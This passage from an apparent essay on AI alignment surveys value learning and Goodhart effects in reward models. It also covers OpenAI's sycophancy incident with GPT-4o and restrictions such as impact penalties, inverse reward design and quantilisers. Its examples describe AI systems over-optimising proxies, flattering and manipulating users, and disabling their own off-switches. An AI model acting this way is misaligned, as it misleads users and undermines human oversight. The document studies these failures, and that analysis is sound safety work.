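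The agenda also raises the question of how much the designers should decide by hand. Steiner compares it to early work on image recognition, in which researchers designed features and rules themselves. Much larger models with far fewer hand-made parts later did better. When his interviewer raised a similar objection, Armstrong answered that researchers in image recognition can check whether a label is correct. There is no ideal set of preferences to check against, so designers cannot tell from the data whether a synthesis has simplified too much, and they have to rule out some results in advance. This is a fair reply, but it also applies to Armstrong's own choices, since no test can show that they were right.

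Armstrong defends at length his choice to keep *U*<sub>H</sub> close to the person as they are now. Some philosophers would have people revise their preferences until these agree with their meta-preferences, a state called reflective equilibrium. Armstrong objects that very simple preferences reach this state most easily, so the process may discard much of what people care about. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. Each improved version extends its compassion further, to insects and then to rocks, until the last one gets rid of humans because they damage mountains.

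### Are preferences the right material?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* agrees that people construct their preferences, but concludes that an AI should not treat preferences as basic. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reasons. Those reasons involve concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which both describe an action and evaluate it. To judge whether someone was helpful, for instance, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do. An AI that doesn't know the reasons is unlikely to extend a preference to new cases in ways the person would endorse. This criticism applies less to Armstrong's method than to learning from choices alone, since each partial preference comes with the mental model that produced it, although the final sum contains only scores and weights.

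The paper also argues that some values have no common scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where they face a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and still not consider the two equally good. In the paper's proposed three-stage model of human decisions, people evaluate the options by several standards, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then decide. The second stage can leave some options unranked, but *U*<sub>H</sub> gives every option a number, so it ranks the two countries even when the person cannot.

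The usual argument for ranking every option is that gaps in the ranking can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose our emigrant has no preference between the democracy and the secure country. They might move to the secure country and later accept a return to the democracy on slightly worse terms, ending up worse off than if they had never left. To prevent this, the paper uses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's rule that an agent should never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the emigrant would refuse the worse terms and avoid the loss.

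The rule does not resolve Armstrong's other complaint, because where the emigrant ends up still depends on which offer comes first. The central disagreement seems to me to be whether that is a defect. In the paper's favour, there is a serious worry that an AI with a complete ranking might steer people towards one kind of career or society before they had formed any preference about it. The egg on the conveyor belt shows how such a ranking could arise from just a default setting.

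As an alternative, the paper proposes AI systems that have complete preferences within each task but none between tasks, so they would have no reason to push their users towards easier requests. It says nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. More broadly, it recommends aligning each AI with standards that the people affected would negotiate for its role, such as those of a good assistant. That would avoid having to work out everything a person values, though the AI would still need to apply concepts like harm and helpfulness in unfamiliar situations.

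### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later work concentrated on this problem of unfamiliar situations. He had presented the agenda as version 0.9, a draft to improve with criticism. By 2022 he was working on what he calls concept extrapolation at the company Aligned AI. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explained to Filan that an AI's goals depend on certain concepts, which may break down as the AI learns more about the world. He calls this model splintering. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to carry the old concepts over to the new model. Sometimes a concept has one obvious successor, as energy did after relativity. Temperature has at least two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

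His team published a test of this using images. In the training images, smiling people have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people have the word "sad", so an AI could learn to recognise either the faces or the words. The test then shows it images in which the word doesn't match the face. To pass, the AI must detect the mismatch and offer several candidates for what its goal might have been.

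A simpler task shows where the candidates come from. Each training image contains either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve and line is also a feature that an AI could use to tell the images apart. New, unlabeled images can show which of these features to separate. If some contain a zero above a one, the AI should separate the upper and lower digits. If the left and right halves of a digit don't match, it should separate the halves instead.

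Armstrong strongly believes, but has not proved, that this approach could partly solve symbol grounding. Suppose an AI learns its goal from videos of happy people. The best-fitting explanation is that the videos themselves are valuable, so the AI would fill the universe with videos. If designers could rule that out, he expects the next-best explanation to involve actual happy people, because any good model of the world already includes them. Explaining the videos in terms of stock prices, for example, would be much harder.

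The image tests offer limited support for this, because a person can look at the candidates and recognise the right one. Armstrong considers the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women a successful extrapolation in morality, but we judge it as people who already accept the result. A truly new situation would have no accepted answer yet. He told Filan that no theory shows whether human values can be extended safely to such situations, and that researchers would have to find out largely by experiment. He also did not know whether it would be better to extend people's ordinary preferences first and then fit them to their meta-preferences, or to start with the meta-preferences.

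## What happens when an imperfect model is maximised

No real AI could carry out Armstrong's procedure exactly, because *U*<sub>H</sub> depends on millions of judgements that a person would make only if asked. The AI would have to use an approximation, *V*<sub>H</sub>. Armstrong expects the two functions to differ in many formal senses, perhaps by a lot. But he argues in his agenda that if an AI maximised *V*<sub>H</sub>, the resulting world would rank highly according to *U*<sub>H</sub>.

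### The argument from approximation

Armstrong imagines an AI that puts an end to all meaningful human contact, because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain. Anyone can tell that most people's preferences do not favour total loneliness. If this is clear to us, he argues, it will be even clearer to a very intelligent AI, so the AI will avoid this failure. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

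1. The ideal procedure would give terrible outcomes a low score.
2. People who considered a terrible outcome could recognise it as terrible.
3. A sufficiently capable AI could recognise it too.
4. The AI uses this ability when it works out *V*<sub>H</sub>.

It follows that *V*<sub>H</sub> gives terrible outcomes a low score, even if it ranks the good ones inaccurately. Armstrong warns that such arguments need care, but he finds it hard to imagine a failure that people would clearly understand and a smart AI would not.

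The second premise is less obvious than it looks, because a world might be terrible in a way nobody could describe. Armstrong has argued that no such world can exist. In a passage quoted in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he adds that people may well be uncertain about their values in ways an AI's model cannot include, and he considers this far more likely.

A commenter on the agenda questioned the fourth premise. As the commenter understood the plan, a purpose-built algorithm would infer and combine the preferences, and engineers would then install the resulting utility function in the AI. The AI's intelligence would play no part in the synthesis, so it could not be a reason to trust the synthesis. Armstrong replied that he had meant a smart AI that approximates the ideal procedure itself. The commenter then asked how anyone would tell an AI to aim for what the ideal procedure would produce.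 Armstrong's short answer was to give the AI a way of grounding the symbols, a definition of the target and a list of valid ways to approximate it. He said this needed more research.

The argument works for only one of these two designs. Suppose engineers compute *V*<sub>H</sub> once and install it as the AI's goal. If *V*<sub>H</sub> assigns a high value to loneliness, the AI may understand that people would hate the result, but it will have no reason to correct the mistake. An AI whose goal is *U*<sub>H</sub>, and which treats *V*<sub>H</sub> as its current best estimate of that goal, does have a reason. Barnett's critics can make the same complaint about language models, which can predict disapproval without acting on it.

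### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the first design when the installed function omits something the person values. They describe the world by *L* attributes, such as health or free time. The person's utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only some combinations are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum. The person gives a robot a proxy, a substitute utility function that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

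Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use what that frees up to raise one the model includes.

That need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem identifies when it is a disaster. Let *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that state *s* is feasible, and suppose that for every number *u* the set

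$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any proxy that omits an attribute and any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually brings the person down to that level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse: without compactness there is no such guarantee. Diminishing returns are one common reason for the condition to hold.

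Suppose nine units of resources have to cover three goods, and a person's true utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require a utility function that has a value everywhere, and ln 0 has none, so this is a close analogue of their theorem and not a strict instance.) The proxy includes only the first two goods:

| Split | Proxy score | True utility |
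|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 5) | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| (3.5, 3.5, 2) | 2.51 | 3.20 |
| (4.4, 4.4, 0.2) | 2.96 | 1.35 |
| (4.49, 4.49, 0.02) | 3.00 | −0.91 |
| approaching (4.5, 4.5, 0) | approaching 3.01 | falls without bound |

The even split is the best one. If the robot starts there, its first move, to (3.5, 3.5, 2), makes the person worse off by only 0.10. The larger losses come as the robot gains the last few hundredths of a point on the proxy. If the robot starts from (2, 2, 5) instead, it makes the person better off at first, so someone who checked on it early would conclude that the proxy was working.

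Armstrong could answer that *V*<sub>H</sub> is imprecise but doesn't leave whole goods out. The example partly supports him. If the proxy includes the third good at half its proper weight, the robot settles at (3.6, 3.6, 1.8), with a true utility of 3.15. Even at a tenth of the proper weight, true utility is 2.06. However, the proxy also has to get the shape of the function right. If it adds up the amounts and counts each unit of the third good as 0.9, it is only slightly wrong about the relative value of the goods, but the robot will again allocate nothing to the third good.

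Armstrong makes a similar distinction in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. If an AI's goal mentions only world GDP and human survival, he writes, no function of those two variables will make it care whether people are happy. He then supposes that the AI has a complete list of variables, which he sorts by how they matter. Some are valuable roughly in proportion to their amount. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary for anything else to count, and some, such as suffering, are disastrous beyond a certain point. An error in the numbers usually does little harm, but an AI that treats a necessary variable as merely valuable may trade it away. So *V*<sub>H</sub> can be imprecise about quantities, but it needs to include nearly all the relevant variables and classify each one correctly.

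### The Goodhart effect in reward models

An imperfect measure often diverges from its target once someone optimises it. Researchers call this a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Developers can measure the effect by training a language model against a reward model as hard as they like and checking how the quality of its answers changes.

Judging the quality of answers at every stage would take a very large number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. Finally, they optimised answers against the proxies and scored those answers with the gold model.

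One way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Another is reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the language model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold score *R* follows

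$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall, as true utility does in the table when the robot starts from (2, 2, 5). Under the formula for best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and then tested it successfully with *n* up to 60,000.

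Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random error would not necessarily make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with equal spread. Then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score keeps rising, only more slowly. Since the measured gold scores fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have had some other distribution or that a different kind of Goodhart effect was involved. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the distribution matters. When extreme values and extreme errors are both very rare, a high score most likely comes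 from a moderate amount of each. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, the highest scores come mostly from errors.

The problem also occurs in methods, such as direct preference optimisation, that train a language model directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods surprisingly well, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

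More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of the possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that, whatever method one uses, the average gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

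Here *K* is the permitted divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. More optimisation raises the limit on the possible gain only until *K* reaches the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that point, further optimisation doesn't raise the limit and risks over-optimising the proxy.

The logarithm appears because choosing an answer is like picking the highest of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

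Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results. This is good evidence about how quickly a learned copy stops being useful. But in these experiments, as in those of Gao and colleagues, the gold model's scores define "true" quality, so the experiments can't detect any mistakes the gold model makes about people.

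### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model too sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

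OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The GPT-4o update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

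The tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. By the Sunday after the release, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started the full reversal on Monday.

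The user test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on whether people liked the answers at the time. The testers applied a different standard, and their vague unease proved to be better evidence. OpenAI's account of the causes is preliminary, and the company made several changes at once, so the episode does not measure over-optimisation as cleanly as the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

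GPT-4o's sycophancy gives some reason to doubt Armstrong's fourth premise. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company hadn't overlooked the value involved. A model as capable as GPT-4o could probably have identified many of the flattering answers as flattery, but training did not make it use that ability when choosing what to say. People noticed the problem within days and could restore the old version, which would not be possible after every mistake.

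### Uncertainty about the utility function

Armstrong's main reply to Goodhart problems is that the AI should take its ignorance into account. It should consider many possible utility functions and maximise their average, weighted by probability, as Dewey's value learners do. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* he imagines an AI with 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 variables. It knows that people care about five specific variables and 100 of the others, but it doesn't know which 100.

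An AI that maximises the five known variables gives each of them 200 units and ignores the rest. If it maximises the expected average of everything people care about, it also puts some resources into the unknown variables, but almost none into those that take unusually many resources to improve. People would probably lose something important that way. So Armstrong has the AI maximise the expected *lowest* value among the variables people care about. With 40 of these resource-intensive variables, the chance that people care about none of them is below 2%, and the AI raises all 1,005 variables. It spreads its effort this cautiously because Armstrong wrote into its goal that losing any one thing people care about is very bad.

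*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) examines why averaging alone isn't enough. In its example, a robot earns a reward for each turn it spends on one of two squares, but doesn't know which one. If it thinks the left square has a 50.1% chance of being the rewarded one, its best plan is to go left and stay there for ever. On average this does better than walking back and forth, which wastes turns in between, even though it looks like a blatant Goodhart effect. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the best plan is to keep returning to both. Armstrong concludes that people fear such extreme plans because they know their own values have diminishing returns, while the examples they discuss usually don't include them.

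Armstrong lists further conditions. The correct utility function has to be among the candidates, without a penalty for being complicated. He considers this the hardest condition to ensure. The candidates also need comparable scales, or the AI will focus on whichever one offers enormous scores for little effort. Shah noted in a comment the further limitation that the robot cannot learn anything more about its reward. He thinks that when an AI can gather more information, fixing on the current average is almost always worse.

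*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* disputes the whole approach. An average of many slightly wrong utility functions is itself a slightly wrong utility function, so strong optimisation should break it too, though perhaps a little later. Averaging also may not protect the correct function. Suppose three candidates are equally likely. An outcome that scores 10, 10 and −15 has a higher average than one that scores 1 on all three, and the third candidate may be the correct one. The discussion under the essay includes an AI that is equally unsure whether to make paperclips or staples. It makes only whichever is more efficient, instead of half of each.

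Armstrong answered that this happens only when losses are roughly proportional. If the −15 were −100, because losing some key variable is a catastrophe under the third candidate, the AI would choose the safe outcome. He also said that a massive enough set of candidates is sure to include *U*<sub>H</sub>, because he defines it by a construction. His critic agreed that the extra information helps, but doubted that an AI could work with such a set in practice, and pointed out that people don't exactly have a utility function.

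Each side seems right about a different case. Uncertainty protects the things the AI suspects might matter, and protects them well if the AI also knows how much people would mind losing them. It doesn't protect anything missing from every candidate model.

### Stopping short of the maximum

In the nine-unit example, most of the damage comes late, so another response is to optimise less. Gao and colleagues found that penalising divergence from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also warn that divergence is an imperfect measure of danger, since a very small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* gives some support to choosing randomly among good options instead of always taking the best, and to optimising more as the AI becomes surer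 of the goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two other limits can work. One is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. If the third good has to stay at 3 and the robot starts from (2, 4, 3), it can only move towards (3, 3, 3), and every gain on the proxy is a real gain. But a designer who has forgotten an attribute will find it hard to tell the robot not to change it.

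The other is to let the person replace the proxy from time to time. The proxy should include the attributes where a small increase would currently help most for the resources it uses. At (2, 2, 5) those are the first two goods, and the robot makes things better until it reaches the even split, where the person has to stop it. This works only if the robot moves slowly enough for the person to react, does not interfere with the replacement, and does not waste resources. A robot that might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain on the proxy could do harm immediately, and the only safe option would be to switch it off at once.

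Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person can replace the proxy regularly and the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, the process converges on the best possible state. They acknowledge that each requirement would be difficult to implement.

### How fragile are human values?

People who expect disaster from maximising an imperfect model often appeal to the fragility of value. *Complexity of value*, a forum wiki entry, defines this as the claim that leaving out even one minor component of what we value could produce a future most people today would reject. It compares the omission to getting one digit of a friend's phone number wrong, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. A future that had everything we value except novelty might consist of people repeating a single ideal experience for ever.

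The phone number comparison fits some errors but not others. In the example, halving the weight of the third good lowered true utility by 0.15, while omitting it lost everything. Even omission is harmless if the goods can replace each other. If true utility were the plain sum of the three amounts, every split of the nine units would be worth 9, including the one with nothing for the third good. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether enough of one valuable thing can make up for the complete loss of another. Armstrong doesn't think it can, and writes that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not equivalent to an ideal one. He accepts that value is fragile in this sense and wants to tell the AI so.

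The thesis also assumes strong optimisation. Parents, employers and governments all act on incomplete ideas of what people value, and the results are often bad but seldom without any value. They have limited power, other people resist them, and they can change their minds. An AI that searched a vast range of possible futures for the highest-scoring one would have none of these limits, and it would be especially likely to find futures that its model overrates.

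Models learned from human writing should be less likely to leave out a value entirely than goals written by hand. A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about boredom and would probably rate the endless repetition as bad if someone described it. Its judgement may not be reliable for futures unlike anything people have written about, and a powerful maximiser would have reason to search among those futures.

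## Using an imperfect model as a restriction

An AI is less likely to seek out those overrated futures if it doesn't maximise its model of human values. It could have some other goal, such as answering a question, and use the model only to rule out actions that people would object to. The model would have to identify bad actions, but not which of the others is best. This is the second stage of the idea from the exchange under Armstrong's post.

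### How much of human values a restriction needs

Armstrong argues in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* that we can't restrict an AI, for example by requiring it to have a low impact on the world, without modelling human values. He imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red and a blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the developers can't remember which.

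The yellow light is obviously low-impact, and the war is not. But suppose a utility function gives a world 100 points if no yellow light shines in that room during that hour, and an astronomically negative score if one does. Under this function, starting the war is the low-impact choice. We can reject the function as stupid, but then we are relying on our own values. A definition that requires low impact under every possible utility function must include this one.

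Armstrong makes the same point about physical changes. Strictly speaking, every action is irreversible, and its effects spread at the speed of light. A robot that walks around a vase still permanently disturbs the air in the room. If a measure of impact counts the vase and ignores the air, somebody has already decided what is important. Researchers can easily overlook that decision because they often make it when they build the model, for example by simulating a room with a vase but no air.

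Armstrong nevertheless concludes that the values needed for such a restriction are strictly easier to define than a utility function that an AI could safely maximise. People disagree a great deal about morality, but almost everyone would agree that a low-impact robot shouldn't needlessly smash vases and needn't worry about air currents. The same restriction is compatible with many complete utility functions, so designers don't have to choose between them first. His conclusion seems right for vases and wars, but people agree much less about which kinds of persuasion are manipulative.

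In the comments, Shah asked whether Armstrong wanted near-certainty, such as a risk of failure below one in a billion. Shah agreed that this level of confidence would require designers to define the values, and that doing so would be much harder than the rest of the problem. He had a similar complaint about impact measures, which he thought either fail to prevent catastrophes or stop the AI from doing anything useful. But unlike Armstrong, he wouldn't extend the argument to corrigibility, an AI's disposition to keep people informed and in control. Armstrong answered that he had tried to make both impact measures and corrigibility work and had met similar problems each time.

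Shah pointed out that programmers often get decent results on problems that are impossible to solve in full generality. He thought an AI that had learned sensible concepts probably wouldn't take the yellow-light function seriously. Armstrong replied that this was his point: somebody has to at least partly define which utility functions are reasonable. Shah didn't think the definition had to be formal. He thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, though not one-in-a-billion confidence.

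Language models make Shah's position more plausible than it was at the time, because they can recognise a silly goal without a formal definition of silliness. But they learned to do this from human writing, so the restriction still draws on human values. Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on measures of impact, told Filan on AXRP (2021) that she largely agreed with Shah that no such measure can be both useful and independent of values.

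### An approval threshold

The simplest restriction uses an approval function *A* and a minimum rating *t*. The AI pursues its own goal *G*, but only through actions that meet the minimum:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a:\,A(a)\,\ge\,t} G(a)$$

In the chess example, Arthur maximises Hugh's approval, so he makes the solid knight move. An AI that tries to win subject to an approval threshold of 0.1 plays the queen sacrifice, which Hugh rated 0.2. This raises its chance of winning from 60% to 90%. The AI can use skill that Hugh lacks and still doesn't cheat.

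If the threshold were 0.5, the AI would play the knight move too. If Hugh's model mistakenly assigned 0.15 to a subtle form of cheating, a threshold of 0.1 would allow it, and the AI would cheat if that offered better odds than the sacrifice. Designers therefore have to decide how many good actions to give up to exclude bad ones that the model overrates.

How well a threshold works also depends on how the AI chooses among the actions that pass. Suppose an AI can send any of 1,000 messages, 10 of them manipulative, and a filter passes all 990 honest messages and one manipulative one. If the AI picks one of these 991 messages at random, the chance of manipulation is about 0.1%, compared with 1% without the filter.

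Now suppose the AI picks the most persuasive message that passes. Manipulative messages may well be unusually persuasive, and if the missed one is more persuasive than all 990 honest ones, the AI will select it every time. The filter has removed 90% of the manipulative messages, yet the AI manipulates people just as often as it would without a filter. This can happen even if the AI doesn't know that the filter made a mistake and doesn't want to manipulate anyone, as long as it is good at finding persuasive messages.

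### A veto by any plausible utility function

If designers are unsure which utility function is right, they could let every plausible candidate veto an action. With *a*<sub>0</sub> for doing nothing, or some other safe default, the AI may take an action *a* only if

$$U(a) \ge U(a_0) \quad \text{for every } U \in \mathcal{U}$$

where 𝒰 is the set of candidates. This is stricter than averaging them, since a large gain under one candidate can't compensate for a loss under another.

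The set can't include every possible utility function, because for any given action, some function rates it as bad, as Armstrong's yellow light shows. Even a sensible set can block too much. Suppose each candidate wrongly rates 5% of harmless actions as bad, independently of the others. With 20 candidates, about 36% of harmless actions pass all of them, and with 100 candidates only about 0.6% do.

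*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) shows one way to find the candidates. In its example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. The function works when she tests it on terrain with only dirt and grass, but the robot then meets lava, which she never considered. A robot that optimizes the reward function as written may drive straight through the lava.

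Inverse reward design treats the reward function the engineer wrote as evidence about what she wants. It applies the same noisy-rationality model to her choice of function, assuming that she probably chose one that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. That environment had no lava, so a reward function that severely punishes lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it.

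Suppose the robot can cross a square of lava and reach the target in 4 steps, or go around in 8. Each step costs 1 point, and three values for the lava are equally likely:

| Value of the lava square | Total for crossing | Total for going around |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 20 | 16 | −8 |
| **Average** | **−4** | **−8** |
| **Worst case** | **−24** | **−8** |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the candidate reward functions drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward, so it goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the candidates.

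Planning for the worst case doesn't always give each candidate a veto, because the result depends on where each candidate's zero is set. If the zeros are set arbitrarily so that one action scores 0 under every candidate, the robot will take that action unless some alternative scores above 0 under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference point. If the reference is staying put, which then scores 0 under every candidate, the robot never takes an action that scores lower than staying put under any candidate, so each candidate has a veto. In their trials, a reference based on typical behaviour in the training environment worked best.

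The method was tested on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still entered lava less often than a robot that took its reward function literally. The method did worse when the engineer's reward function relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

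The table also shows that this caution can make the robot avoid good things. If the unfamiliar square had contained gold, the three candidate values would have been the same, and the robot would have avoided the gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the robot will need to ask its designer more questions. Like averaging, the method can't protect anything that every candidate leaves out.

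### Preserving other options

Instead of giving each goal a veto, an AI could add up its effects on many goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an AI for changing its own ability to achieve goals other than its main one. They call the method attainable utility preservation. It replaces the reward *R* with

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

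*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*,*a*) is the amount of auxiliary reward *i* that the AI could collect if it took action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards discounted. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine loses the ability to make many kinds of product, so it incurs a large penalty even if nobody told it to protect the machine.

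The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An AI that prevents people from switching it off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. If the penalty covered only losses, it would not apply here.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated worlds, using randomly generated auxiliary rewards. In one world, the AI could reach its goal by pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, or by taking a path that avoided this. Five of these rewards were enough to produce careful behaviour. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single random reward was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulated worlds.

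The strength of the penalty, λ, has to be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the AI could earn no auxiliary reward. The fraction in the formula was then 1, so the AI received 1 − λ for finishing. When λ was above 1, it never finished. A version that compared only one step ahead also failed to let people switch the AI off, because disabling the switch made little difference at the next step, although it made a large difference later.

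These results are not clearly a counterexample to Armstrong, even though random goals contain no information about human values, because the simulated worlds contained little the agent could affect except things people might care about, such as crates, vases and a person. In a real room, most random goals would concern the positions of air molecules, so a low penalty would be little evidence that the agent had left the vase intact.

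A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that he had confused effects on utility with effects on *attainable* utility. The distinction helps with the yellow light. A nuclear war would destroy the ability to achieve almost any goal, while the light interferes with very few. A sum over many goals with limited scores will therefore usually penalise the war far more. However, somebody has to choose which goals to include, and the sum depends on that choice.

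Turner later proposed a criterion called non-obstruction, which concerns the abilities of people instead of those of the AI. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on never leaves the person less able to achieve any goal in the set:

$$V_P(\text{on}) \ge V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P$$

*V*<sub>P</sub> is how well the person would do if *P* were their goal and they acted on it. In Turner's example, someone can get doughnuts or dogs without the AI, but the AI will always produce pancakes once they switch it on. This obstructs anyone who prefers dogs or doughnuts to pancakes. If the AI left the choice to the person, it wouldn't have to know which they preferred.

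An AI fails the non-obstruction test if switching it on would make people less able to achieve even one goal in the set. The set has to leave out silly goals, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, so choosing it also depends on a few human values. Turner offers the criterion as a way to think about what we want from an AI. Nobody knows how to calculate what a person would do to pursue every goal they might have.

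### Choosing at random among the better actions

A different kind of restriction limits how hard the AI searches. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantiliser", which starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and chooses at random from the best fraction *q*, such as the top 10%.

This makes the actions in the best fraction 1/*q* times as likely as before and rules out the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. For any harm *c* that is never negative,

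$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[c]$$

With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of choosing an ordinary action. This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or includes it in the utility function. Picking the best of *n* random drafts, as Gao and colleagues did with language models, has the same kind of limit, because it can't make any draft more than *n* times as likely as it would be in a single random draw.

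In the message example, the 991 messages that pass the filter can serve as the ordinary actions. Suppose the missed message is the most persuasive of all, and that the AI faces 100 similar choices in a row:

| How the AI chooses | Chance of manipulation per message | Chance of at least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 10% |
| From the most persuasive 10% | 1% | 64% |
| From the most persuasive 1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
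| The most persuasive | 100% | 100% |

The filter and the quantiliser work well together. If all ten manipulative messages were among the most persuasive tenth, a 10% quantiliser would manipulate people 10% of the time without the filter and 1% of the time with it. The AI that always picks the most persuasive message doesn't get this benefit.

The right-hand column shows why repeated choices are a problem even when each one is fairly safe. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The limit on harm is only as good as the starting distribution. *When to use quantilization* illustrates the underlying assumption with a teacher who may forget to penalise some failures but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. If people often send manipulative messages, a quantiliser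 based on their messages may send even more.

Quantilisation also makes the AI less capable. If a brilliant honest explanation is the best of 991 messages, a 10% quantiliser sends it only about 1% of the time. If a task needed a plan that no person would ever think of, the AI might have no chance of choosing it.

### A recent test with weaker overseers

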